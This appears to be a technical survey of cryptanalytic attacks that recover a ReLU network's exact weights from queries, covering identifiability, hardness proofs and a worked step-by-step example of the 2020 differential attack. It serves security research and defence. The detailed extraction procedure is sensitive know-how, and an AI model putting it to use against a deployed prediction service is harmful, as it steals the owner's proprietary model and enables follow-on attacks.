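# Cryptanalytic Extraction of Exact Neural Network Parameters

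## ReLU networks, query access and what counts as extraction

Cryptanalytic extraction is a family of attacks that recover a neural network's parameters from its outputs. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the network and computes the parameters from the inputs and outputs, much as a cryptanalyst computes a secret key from chosen messages and their encryptions. The attacker cannot access the file that stores the network or the machine that runs it. Papers in the field call a target that can only be queried in this way an oracle. Examples include a paid prediction service and an obfuscated model that a company ships inside an app.

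Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, name two motives for extracting a model's weights, theft and reconnaissance. A thief saves the cost of collecting data, tuning and training. In reconnaissance, an attacker uses the weights to prepare another attack, such as finding messages that evade a spam filter, reconstructing faces from a face-recognition model, or recovering credit card numbers from a language model trained on private text. Extraction also matters to cryptographers because secure inference protocols, which let a client and a server evaluate a model together while keeping the input and the weights private, do not hide what the predictions themselves reveal. Researchers in that area have often assumed that the predictions reveal little.

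### The network and its notation

Most of the attacks target fully connected ReLU networks. Layer $j$ of such a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases:

$$f_j(x) = A^{(j)}x + b^{(j)}.$$

Between layers, the function $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, acts on each coordinate separately. It lets positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. With $k$ hidden layers the whole network is

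$$f = f_{k+1} \circ \sigma \circ f_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ f_1.$$

Each row of $A^{(j)}$, with its bias, belongs to one neuron. A neuron is active on an input if its value before the ReLU is positive. The last layer has no ReLU, so its outputs (called logits in a classifier) can take any value.

A string of layer widths describes the architecture. A 784-128-1 network takes 784 numbers, for instance the pixels of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, passes them through one hidden layer of 128 neurons and returns a single number. It has 784 × 128 + 128 × 1 = 100,480 weights and 129 biases. A bracketed exponent gives the number of consecutive layers with the same width. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) attacks a $3072\text{-}256^{(8)}\text{-}10$ network, which has eight hidden layers of 256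 neurons each.

### Why the network is piecewise linear

The ReLU is the only nonlinear step, and for any one input it does something very simple: it multiplies each neuron's value by one or by zero. So for an input $x$ one can write the ReLUs of layer $j$ as a diagonal matrix $I^{(j)}$, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The layers then collapse into one affine map:

$$f(x) = A^{(k+1)} I^{(k)} A^{(k)} \cdots I^{(1)} A^{(1)} x + \beta = \Gamma x + \beta.$$

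The matrices $I^{(j)}$, and therefore $\Gamma$ and $\beta$, stay fixed as long as no neuron switches on or off. The list of active neurons is the activation pattern of $x$, and a connected set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Within a linear region, the network computes a single affine function, $\Gamma x + \beta$.

A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs and two hidden neurons, with values $p = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $q = x_1 - x_2$ before the ReLU, and the output

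$$f = \max(p, 0) + 2\max(q, 0) - 2.$$

Where both neurons are active, $f = 3x_1 - x_2 - 3$. On the side of the line $x_1 = x_2$ where $q$ is negative, $f = x_1 + x_2 - 3$. The two formulas agree on the line, so the output is continuous there, but its gradient changes from $(3, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(2, -2)$, a multiple of $q$'s incoming weights $(1, -1)$. A critical point of a neuron is an input at which the neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly zero. Attacks on raw outputs exploit the change of gradient at these points.

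### Flat surfaces and bent ones

The critical points of a first-layer neuron satisfy one linear equation in the input, so they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Because earlier layers process the input before it reaches a deeper neuron, the linear equation for that neuron's critical points differs in each linear region of those layers. The critical points therefore form flat pieces that meet at an angle.

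The small network shows this if its output passes through another ReLU and so becomes a neuron of a second hidden layer. On the side where $x_2 > x_1$, the critical surface $f = 0$ is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. The surface meets $q$'s line at (1.5, 1.5) and turns, following $3x_1 - x_2 = 3$ to (1, 0). There $p$ switches off, and the surface turns again, onto $x_1 - x_2 = 1$.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved the converse, that it bends at every such intersection, except in a negligible set of networks and provided that neighbouring regions have different affine maps. If two boundaries cross and one bends, the one that bends belongs to the neuron in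 the deeper layer. How sharply it bends gives the weight between the two neurons. A complete map of the boundaries would therefore be enough to recover the architecture and the weights, as long as the boundaries of connected neurons intersect.

Drawing that map region by region is infeasible. If $m$ hyperplanes are in general position and $m$ is no larger than the input dimension, they cut the space into $2^m$ pieces, so a 784-128-1 network has $2^{128}$ linear regions. But all of these come from only 128 hyperplanes, and each hyperplane has the same equation wherever one crosses it. In deeper networks, the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick found that for randomly initialised networks the average number has a bound that depends on the number of neurons and the input dimension, not on depth. In two-dimensional slices through the input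 space of networks training on digit images, they counted roughly half the square of the number of neurons, and training changed this little. They also point out that if a whole layer is inactive, neighbouring activation patterns can produce the same affine map, and then the boundary between them cannot be detected from the output.

### Three things a copy can be

"Stealing a model" can refer to goals of very different difficulty, which Jagielski and colleagues distinguish. For task accuracy, the copy only has to give correct answers on the kind of data the target was built for. For fidelity, it has to give the same answers as the target, including the mistakes, on some chosen distribution of inputs. For functional equivalence, it has to give the same output as the target on every possible input, and the attacks that achieve this do so by recovering the weights.

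An attacker can train an accurate copy with few queries. On house-number photographs, Jagielski and colleagues needed the target's labels for only 250 images to train a copy that was right 95.82% of the time, against 97.36% for the target, though their attacker also held the target's other training images, without labels. Fidelity, meaning agreement with the target, is harder to achieve this way. In a separate experiment, copies trained on the answers of a clothing-image classifier agreed with it on 93.4% of test images, but on only about 60% of uniformly random inputs. Starting each copy from the target's own initial weights and feeding it the data in the same order raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%. These disagreements may not matter to an attacker who wants a working product, but they should matter to someone who wants to inspect the target's internal workings.

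A copy can agree closely with its target and still have the wrong weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial weight recovery with training on the target's labels. When they stopped giving the true weights to the step that decides each neuron's sign, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the target. A claim of extraction therefore needs a check of the parameters, or of agreement on inputs far from the test set.

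Literal recovery of the stored numbers is impossible from queries, because one can reorder the neurons of a layer or rescale their weights without changing any output. Rounding errors make perfect equality of outputs unrealistic as well. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the work that set the pattern for most later attacks, therefore measured success with two tolerances. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

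$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that counts as agreement, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. Their copy of a 784-128-1 network reached $\varepsilon = 2^{-26.4}$, about $10^{-8}$, at $\delta = 10^{-9}$. They measured this error by comparing the two models on a billion inputs. Sampling cannot establish $\delta = 0$, which requires agreement on every input, and testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. For $\delta = 0$, they therefore computed an upper bound on the error, $2^{-24.7}$.

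Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) divides the error by the target's output, which makes $\varepsilon$ a relative error.

### How much the oracle returns

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what comes back from each query. Jagielski and colleagues listed five levels of feedback, and Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, numbered them from the hardest for the attacker to the easiest:

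- S1: the most likely class label and nothing more, also called the hard-label setting
- S2: that label with its probability
- S3: the $k$ most likely labels with their probabilities
- S4: the probabilities of all labels
- S5: the raw output, meaning the logits before any conversion to probabilities

The attacker loses fairly little in going from S5 to S4. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, is smooth, so an abrupt change of slope in the logits still shows in the probabilities. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their attack can use either.

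In S1, each query returns only a label, which carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. S5 returns a 64-bit number for each class. Biswas and colleagues caution that the S1 bound applies to a single answer and does not by itself determine how many queries an attack needs. The bigger problem is that the label normally stays the same when an input crosses a critical point, so the attacker cannot see the event that reveals a neuron's weights in S5. The label changes only at a decision boundary, where the two largest logits are equal, and no neuron need switch there. Baum studied label-only queries in 1991 and gave a provable method for networks of up to four neurons, but most later progress came in S5.

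### The network as a cipher

A block cipher is a function $E_k$ that scrambles a message under a secret key $k$. It works in rounds, each of which combines a linear mixing step with small nonlinear substitutions called S-boxes. In a network $f_\theta$, the weights $\theta$ correspond to the key, the layers to the rounds, and the ReLUs to the S-boxes. The nonlinear step is public, and the secret is in the linear step. Queries correspond to chosen plaintexts. The analogy also suggests a method of attack. Differential cryptanalysis compares the encryptions of slightly different messages, and extraction likewise compares the network's outputs for slightly different inputs. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can compute the inputs to the second, and so recover the network one layer at a time.

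Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov inferred from this that it would be very surprising if neural networks resisted chosen-plaintext attacks by accident. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, while the people who train networks aim at accuracy and do not consider such attacks at all. This historical argument is persuasive for small networks under ideal conditions, but it leaves open how much harder attacks become with size, depth and rounding.

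They listed three places where the analogy breaks down:

1. Success means something different. A cryptographer has broken a cipher on showing that its output differs detectably from random, even without learning a single bit of the key. For a network only a total break, one that yields actual parameters, is interesting.
2. Networks are not invertible. They map a large input, such as an image, to a few numbers or just one. A closer relative would be a message authentication code, a keyed function that condenses a long message into a short tag, except that two inputs with the same tag are a failure there and entirely normal in a classifier.
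3. Ciphers compute exactly, in finite arithmetic, and networks compute with rounded real numbers. The 2020 authors consider this the largest difference in practice. In their attack, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer's weights grew to $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can be enough to make the third unrecoverable unless the attacker refines each layer before going on.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) raise a more recent objection in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which studies attacks that measure a chip's power consumption instead of its outputs. In their noise-free simulations, recovering the key of AES, the standard block cipher, took fewer than ten recordings, while exact recovery of even simple networks could take more than 150,000. They attribute the difference to floating-point rounding, which makes different candidate weights indistinguishable, and to the tendency of a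 network to discard variation as data moves through it, where a cipher spreads it. The rounding problem also affects query attacks, although the recording counts do not apply to them.

### The standard assumptions

The 2020 attack, and most of the work that followed it on raw outputs, grants the attacker five things:

- The attacker knows the architecture, that is, the number of layers and their widths.
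- The oracle accepts any vector of real numbers, including ones that no camera or microphone could produce.
- It returns the complete raw output (S5).
- It computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.
- Every activation function is a ReLU, in a fully connected network.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought that ReLU activations were the only essential assumption of their attack and that later work could remove the others. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) has since extended extraction to smooth functions such as GELU and sigmoid, so ReLU is not essential. Hard-label attacks do not need raw outputs, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture.

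Limited numerical precision has been harder to overcome. Qaiss and colleagues ruled out the polynomial-time query attacks for their own targets, larger convolutional networks that compute in 16 bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so an attacker who changes an input by a millionth to measure the slope of an output in that range will usually see no change in the output.

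## What a network's outputs can reveal about its weights

An attacker who knew a network's output for every possible input might still be unable to recover its weights, either because networks with other weights compute the same function or because finding the weights would take far too long. Mathematicians use the term identifiability for whether the function determines the weights. This is a question about information, separate from the computational question of how long the weights take to find, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the other.

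### Changes that no query can detect

Two changes leave the output of every ReLU network as it was. One can reorder the neurons of a hidden layer, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. One can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a number $c > 0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, because

$$\max(cz, 0) = c\,\max(z, 0) \quad \text{for } c > 0.$$

The small network from before computes $f = \max(p, 0) + 2\max(q, 0) - 2$, where $p = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $q = x_1 - x_2$. Replacing $q$ by $10q$ and its outgoing weight 2 by 0.2 does not change $f$.

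The factor has to be positive because the ReLU treats the two sides of zero differently. If one reverses a neuron's weights, the identity that applies is

$$\max(-z, 0) = \max(z, 0) - z.$$

The reversed neuron has the same critical points, and the gradient changes by the same amount there, but the output gains a linear term. In the small network this term is $-2q$, which a few queries would reveal. Attacks therefore tend to recover a neuron in two steps. They use its critical points to find the signature, which is the incoming weights up to a common non-zero factor. They use a separate calculation to find the neuron sign, the one bit that determines on which side of the critical surface the neuron is active.

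Some networks allow further changes. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can merge them. The term $2\max(q, 0)$ could also come from two copies of $q$ with outgoing weights 0.5 and 1.5. One can also drop a dead neuron, whose value before the ReLU is negative on every input. Dead neurons arise easily after the first layer because all incoming values there are zero or positive, so a neuron with only negative weights and a negative bias is never active.

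Each hidden neuron has a free scale, so the number of independent values that queries can determine is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For a 784-128-1 network, this limit is 100,609 − 128 = 100,481. The 128 hidden neurons can also be arranged in any of 128! orders without changing the network's outputs.

### When the function determines the weights

The first identifiability theorems were for smooth networks. In 1994 Charles Fefferman gave conditions under which the function computed by a network with the S-shaped activation tanh determines its architecture and weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the function unchanged, but rescaling them does not. With a ReLU neuron, one can multiply the incoming weights by a positive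 constant and divide the outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the function, but usually cannot flip their signs.

For ReLU networks, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a comparable theorem with narrower conditions in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*. It covers networks with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer and layers that never widen from input to output, on a bounded open set of inputs. For every such architecture, there is a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling, excluding a negligible set of degenerate networks from the comparison. The theorem does not show that any particular trained network has this property.

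The hard part of the proof is assigning critical surfaces to layers. A flat surface need not belong to the first layer, because a deeper neuron's surface can also happen to be flat. A neuron's surface can bend only at the surfaces of neurons in earlier layers, so no surface bends at that of a neuron in the last hidden layer. If one surface bends at a given neuron's surface, a second bends at the first, and so on for $m$ steps, then the given neuron lies at least $m$ layers before the last hidden layer. Phuong and Lampert constructed networks in which every first-layer neuron starts a chain long enough to show that the neuron is in the first layer. They then treated the second layer as a new first layer and repeated the argument.

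*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier et al., 2021) gives conditions on a network that guarantee any network with the same function has equivalent weights. These conditions cover some networks that Phuong and Lampert's theorem does not.

Later results contradicted Phuong and Lampert's conjecture that their theorem would fail for more general architectures. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that identifiable networks exist whenever no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended this in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* to every architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer. In both cases the identifiable networks fill a region of positive volume in the space of weights, so the count above, parameters minus hidden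 neurons, is exact and not just an upper limit.

### Hidden symmetries and how often they occur

A region of positive volume can still be a small one. With a single hidden layer, almost all networks are identifiable. With more hidden layers, networks that allow changes beyond reordering and rescaling also fill a region of positive volume. Grigsby and colleagues call these extra changes hidden symmetries, and besides dead neurons they describe three ways in which such symmetries arise:

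- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input. The weight between them then never affects the output.
- A later ReLU outputs zero over a whole part of the input space and so erases the detail that earlier layers produced there.
- The values that reach a neuron while it is active all lie in a flat subset of lower dimension. One can then tilt the neuron's hyperplane around its intersection with that subset, and no output changes.

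To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 sets of random initial weights for each of several small architectures. For each network, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at a large number of inputs, and found the rank of the resulting matrix. The rank is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the function. If it reaches its theoretical maximum, the only small changes that leave the function the same are rescalings. With three hidden layers, 25%, 48% and 66% of networks reached the maximum when the input and all hidden layers had width 5, 10 and 15, respectively. With five hidden layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did.

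I would be wary of carrying these percentages over to real targets.

The networks were tiny and untrained. A finite sample of inputs can also underestimate the rank, though it cannot overestimate it. Published attacks target networks with hundreds of inputs, which should help, but many of these networks are also deeper, which should hurt. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly.

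The rank also misses any jump to a distant set of weights. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe jumps that reverse neuron signs. A simple case is a last hidden layer that feeds one output and receives two values $h_1, h_2 \ge 0$ from the layer before:

$$\max(h_1 - h_2, 0) + \max(h_1 + 3h_2, 0) = \max(h_2 - h_1, 0) + \max(2h_1 + 2h_2, 0).$$

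The two sides are equal for all non-negative $h_1$ and $h_2$, even though the first neuron has opposite signs on each side. The second neuron is always active, so it is linear and can absorb the linear term created by reversing the first neuron's sign. In such a layer, both signs can produce the same outputs, so an attack cannot determine which one the original network used.

Removing duplicate and dead neurons does not guarantee that a network's outputs determine its weights uniquely. Grillo and Montúfar found regions of weights where the network cannot be made smaller without changing its outputs, yet its weights can still vary without changing them. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the complete network is not.

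None of this matters to an attacker who only wants a functionally equivalent copy, because any weights that compute the same function are good enough. Some weights affect the output only at inputs the attack never reaches, which is a separate problem that becomes serious in deep networks.

### Reconstructing a network from its bends

Rolnick and Körding turned the geometry of critical surfaces into a procedure that needs only queries and no knowledge of the architecture:

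1. Draw long random line segments through the input space and search each one for changes of slope, which mark critical points.
2. Around each critical point, search many short segments for neighbouring critical points and fit a hyperplane to them.
3. Query the network near distant points of that hyperplane. If the slope changes there too, the surface is flat throughout and the neuron belongs to the first layer. The equation of the hyperplane gives its signature.
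4. From each remaining critical point, follow the surface until it meets the surface of a neuron already found. Fit a second hyperplane on the far side and compute the weight between the two neurons from the bend.

The small network shows the last step, if its output $f$ again serves as a neuron of a second hidden layer. Where the critical surface $f = 0$ meets $q$'s line, its normal vector turns from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$. The attacker knows each normal only up to a factor. Crossing the line adds some multiple $t$ of $q$'s weights $(1, -1)$ to the gradient, so

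$$\mu\,(3, -1) = (1, 1) + t\,(1, -1).$$

The only solution is $\mu = 1$, $t = 2$, and 2 is indeed the weight from $q$. Where $p$ switches off, the normal becomes $(1, -1)$. Solving $\mu\,(1, -1) = (3, -1) - s\,(1, 1)$ gives $s = 1$, the weight from $p$. Any point on the surface then gives the bias. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, $p = 2$ and $q = 0$, so the bias must be $-2$.

The same measurements determine the signs. On the last piece of the surface, only $q$ is active, so the gradient there, $(2, -2)$, is $q$'s contribution. If $q$ had the opposite sign, neither neuron would be active there and the gradient would be zero.

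Rolnick and Körding expected that recovering the first layer would require on the order of $n_{\text{in}} N \log n_1$ queries, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the input dimension, $N$ the total number of neurons and $n_1$ the width of the first layer. For networks of constant width, this is only slightly more than the number of parameters. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of trained and untrained networks with two, three and four layers. They recovered a second layer only in two-layer networks whose first layer had ten neurons, and sometimes missed a small fraction of its weights. Some such gaps are unavoidable because the surfaces of two neurons may never meet.

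### Why choosing the inputs matters

Rolnick and Körding proved that their procedure is correct when its search finds the necessary intersections. They did not prove how long the search takes in deeper layers, and older results on learning networks suggest it could be slow. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training a network of three threshold neurons is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether any choice of weights reproduces all the yes-or-no labels on a given list of inputs. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

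In extraction, a suitable network is known to exist, but finding its weights can still be hard. An algorithm that quickly found weights whenever they exist would also solve Blum and Rivest's problem, since one could run it and check its answer. The attacker's advantage is being able to choose inputs, whereas Blum and Rivest's examples are fixed and may leave the position of the hyperplanes almost entirely undetermined. An attacker with an oracle can take a segment that contains a critical point, halve it, keep the half where the slope changes, and repeat, gaining one bit of precision each time.

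Chen, Klivans and Meka turned this advantage into a theorem in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021). Their randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time on any network $F$ with one hidden layer. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ it outputs a network $F'$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[(F(x) - F'(x))^2\big] \le \epsilon.$$

This bounds the average error over normally distributed inputs, but it does not guarantee recovery of the original weights or a small error on every input. The problem looks much harder when the learner cannot choose the inputs. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) still listed a polynomial-time algorithm for learning general one-hidden-layer networks from random examples as an open problem.

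Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, aimed at exact recovery. Their algorithm for one hidden layer assumes that the weights are in general position, which excludes special coincidences. A second algorithm handles many networks with two hidden layers (the title's "three-layer" counts the output layer), including most whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer. Nobody had previously proved a polynomial-time result for two hidden layers.

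### Hiding a secret function in a network

For deeper networks in general, no such algorithm exists unless standard cryptographic assumptions are false. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which take a bit string and a secret key. No efficient algorithm that queries such a function at chosen bit strings can tell it from a truly random function, so none can predict its value at a new input noticeably better than by guessing. Small groups of ReLUs can imitate logic gates, so a ReLU network of moderate size can compute such a function on bit strings.

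This does not yet prove that extraction is hard, because the guarantee covers only queries at bit strings and the network accepts any vector of real numbers. An attacker can query the network at values between 0 and 1, where the cipher is undefined, look for critical points there, and perhaps work out the weights that contain the key.

Chen and colleagues closed this gap with a construction by Daniely and Vardi. Let $F$ be a network that computes the pseudorandom function. In front of it, the construction places a rounding step for each coordinate $t$ of the input:

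$$N_1(t) = \frac{\max(t + \delta, 0) - \max(t - \delta, 0)}{2\delta}.$$

This is 0 below $-\delta$, 1 above $\delta$, and a steep ramp in between. A second function $N_2(t)$ equals 1 on the ramp and falls to 0 at a distance $2\delta$ from zero. The complete network is

$$G(z) = \max\Big(F(N_1(z)) - \sum_j N_2(z_j),\; 0\Big).$$

If no coordinate of $z$ is on a ramp, $F$ receives a proper bit string. If some coordinate is on a ramp, the sum is at least 1 and $F$ is at most 1, so $G$ outputs zero. $F$'s neurons can switch only while its input changes, which happens only on the ramps, where $G$ outputs zero. An attacker therefore never sees a critical point of $F$. The visible critical points come from the rounding and masking steps, which contain no secret.

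Querying $G$ at real inputs therefore gives no more information than querying $F$ at bit strings. Someone who can query $F$ only at bit strings can compute $G(z)$ for any real $z$ by replacing each positive coordinate with 1 and every other coordinate with 0, querying $F$ at the result, subtracting the sum and applying the ReLU. So an efficient algorithm that copied $G$ from real-valued queries would also predict $F$ from bit-string queries, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

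Chen and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an average squared error of 1/16 or less on this class of networks, for normally distributed inputs. They call their setting learning from label queries, but each query returns the full numerical output rather than a class label. The construction adds two hidden layers to those of $F$. Pseudorandom functions based on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption in public-key cryptography, need four hidden layers, so the hardness result applies to networks with six or more. Learning with Errors, an assumption about noisy linear equations, gives a similar result at some fixed depth. They leave open how many hidden layers, between one and six, make the problem hard. For attackers who have only random examples, they prove hardness at two hidden layers, under a related assumption.

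### What "polynomial time" can mean for an attack

Several papers on practical attacks have "polynomial time" in their titles. The phrase can mean that an attack is fast on typical networks, under conditions such as general position and critical points that the attacker can find. It cannot cover every ReLU network, because an attack that copied all those with six hidden layers in time polynomial in their size would refute the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. The evidence that an attack is fast on typical networks comes partly from experiments, so it matters which networks the researchers attacked and whether those networks had been trained.

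The hardness theorem gives the owner of an ordinary model little protection. $G$ is hard to copy because its designer put a secret function inside it and masked every trace of its neurons. Training an image classifier does neither, and the theorem would still hold even if fast attacks existed for every network ever trained for a practical purpose.

A polynomial bound also doesn't establish that an attack is practical. The exponent may be large, and a bound on the number of queries usually assumes exact real-number answers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, an attacker who repeatedly halves the interval between 1 and 2 runs out of distinct inputs after 52 steps.

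## The 2020 differential attack on ReLU networks

Carlini and colleagues recover a ReLU network one layer at a time. They search for critical points, measure how the output's slope changes there, and compute each neuron's weights from those changes. Their method for the first layer comes from two earlier attacks on networks with one hidden layer.

### The one-hidden-layer attacks

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied an oracle that returns the gradient of the output along with the output itself. A company might publish such gradients to explain its model's decisions, because they indicate which parts of an input mattered. For a linear model one gradient query gives everything away, since the gradient is the weight vector. For a network with $h$ hidden neurons and no biases,

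$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

the gradient is the sum of $w_i A_i$ over the active neurons. Milli and colleagues draw a random line and bisect it until they have two nearby points with different gradients. If only one neuron switches between the two points, the difference of the gradients is $w_i A_i$ or its negative. A random line crosses each neuron's hyperplane once, so $h$ searches find all the neurons, and a system of $2h$ linear equations then gives the signs. They proved that about $h \log h$ queries are enough with high probability, whatever the input dimension, provided that the vectors $A_i$ are linearly independent.

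Ordinary oracles don't return gradients, but an attacker can estimate one from about $d$ queries, where $d$ is the input dimension. Jagielski and colleagues used such estimates to build a working attack, using logits in 64-bit arithmetic. They added a much faster search for critical points and a sign test that changes one neuron at a time. Against digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, their copies gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the labels differed on two images.

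But about one in 10,000 of their slope estimates was wrong. A wrong estimate gives the attacker a wrong weight and therefore a wrong bias, which affects the neuron's value on every input. They also named three obstacles to attacking deeper networks. A critical point could belong to any layer, the attacker controls the inputs of deeper neurons only indirectly, and small errors in the first layer grow in the next. Most of what Carlini and colleagues added in 2020 addresses these obstacles.

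### A two-neuron network from start to finish

A new example, small enough to check by hand, shows the whole procedure for one hidden layer:

$$f = 3\max(2x_1 - x_2 + 1,\, 0) - 2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0) + 0.5.$$

The attacker knows that the network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, but does not know any of the numbers.

The search starts on a line, here $x_2 = 0$. Along it the output has slope 0 up to $x_1 = -0.5$, slope 6 from there to $x_1 = 2$, and slope 4 beyond. Bisection would locate each change in slope with one more bit of precision per step. The faster search computes the location directly when an interval contains exactly one critical point. At $x_1 = -3$ the output is 0.5 and the slope is 0. At $x_1 = 1$ the output is 9.5 and the slope is 6. The lines through these points with these slopes, $y = 0.5$ and $y = 6x_1 + 3.5$, meet at $x_1 = -0.5$, where $y = 0.5$.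 A query at $(-0.5, 0)$ also returns 0.5, so the attacker accepts the point. A different value would have meant that the interval contained several critical points, and the attacker would have split it and tried again.

This check can accept a false critical point. If the attacker had started with the interval from $-3$ to 4, the two lines would have been $y = 0.5$ and $y = 4x_1 + 7.5$, which meet at $x_1 = -1.75$. The output there is also 0.5, so the point would pass and the attacker would miss both real critical points. Carlini and colleagues found such errors to be rare in practice. In this case the next step would expose the error, because the slope is the same on both sides of $-1.75$.

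Let $x^* = (-0.5, 0)$ be the first real critical point, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the unit vectors along the two inputs. The attacker steps a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of the critical surface, to $x^* + \varepsilon e_1$ and $x^* - \varepsilon e_1$. At each of the two points the attacker estimates the derivative of $f$ along every input, written $\alpha_+^i$ and $\alpha_-^i$. All other neurons contribute equally on both sides, so they cancel in the difference:

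$$\alpha_+^i - \alpha_-^i = \pm\, c\, a_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's weight from input $i$ and $c$ is its outgoing weight. The unknown sign is the same for every $i$. To the right of $x^*$ the derivatives are 6 and $-3$, and to the left both are 0, so the jumps are 6 and $-3$. Dividing by the first jump removes $c$ and leaves the signature $(1, -0.5)$. Because the neuron's value is zero at $x^*$, the bias on the same scale is

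$$b = -\big(1 \cdot (-0.5) + (-0.5) \cdot 0\big) = 0.5.$$

The true weights, 2 and $-1$, and the true bias, 1, are twice these values. At the other critical point, $(2, 0)$, both jumps are $-2$, which gives the signature $(1, 1)$ and the bias $-2$.

With rounded numbers this version needs two step sizes, one for leaving the surface and a much smaller one for estimating the derivative. The practical version steps and measures in the same direction $\Delta$, which Liu and colleagues write compactly as

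$$D_\Delta = \frac{f(x^* + \varepsilon\Delta) + f(x^* - \varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x^*)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives 6 along $e_1$ and 3 along $e_2$. The minus sign is lost because the neuron switches on when $x_2$ falls instead of when it rises. To recover the sign, the attacker also measures along $e_1 + e_2$. If the two weights had the same sign, the result would be 6 + 3 = 9. It is 6 − 3 = 3, so the signs are opposite. The extra measurement allows steps that are orders of magnitude larger and so less sensitive to rounding.

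The neuron's overall sign is still missing. To find it, the attacker looks for a direction $v$ that raises the recovered value of the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second neuron alone:

$$v_1 - 0.5v_2 = 1, \qquad v_1 + v_2 = 0.$$

The solution is $v = (2/3, -2/3)$. A query at $x^* + v$ returns 6.5 and a query at $x^* - v$ returns 0.5, the same as at $x^*$. The neuron is therefore active on the side where the recovered value is positive, and $(1, -0.5)$ has the correct sign. If the output had changed on the other side, the attacker would have negated the signature and the bias. For the second neuron, the direction is $(1/3, 2/3)$. Moving in that direction from $(2, 0)$ changes the output from 15.5 to 13.5, and moving in the opposite direction leaves it at 15.5, so the second neuron's sign is also correct.

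Only the output layer remains, and the queries already made are enough to solve for it. At $(-0.5, 0)$ both neurons output zero, so the output bias is 0.5. At $(2, 0)$ the recovered neurons output 2.5 and 0, and $f = 15.5$, so the first outgoing weight is 6. At $(7/3, 2/3)$ they output 2.5 and 1, and $f = 13.5$, so the second is $-2$. The finished copy is

$$\hat f = 6\max(x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5,\, 0) - 2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0) + 0.5.$$

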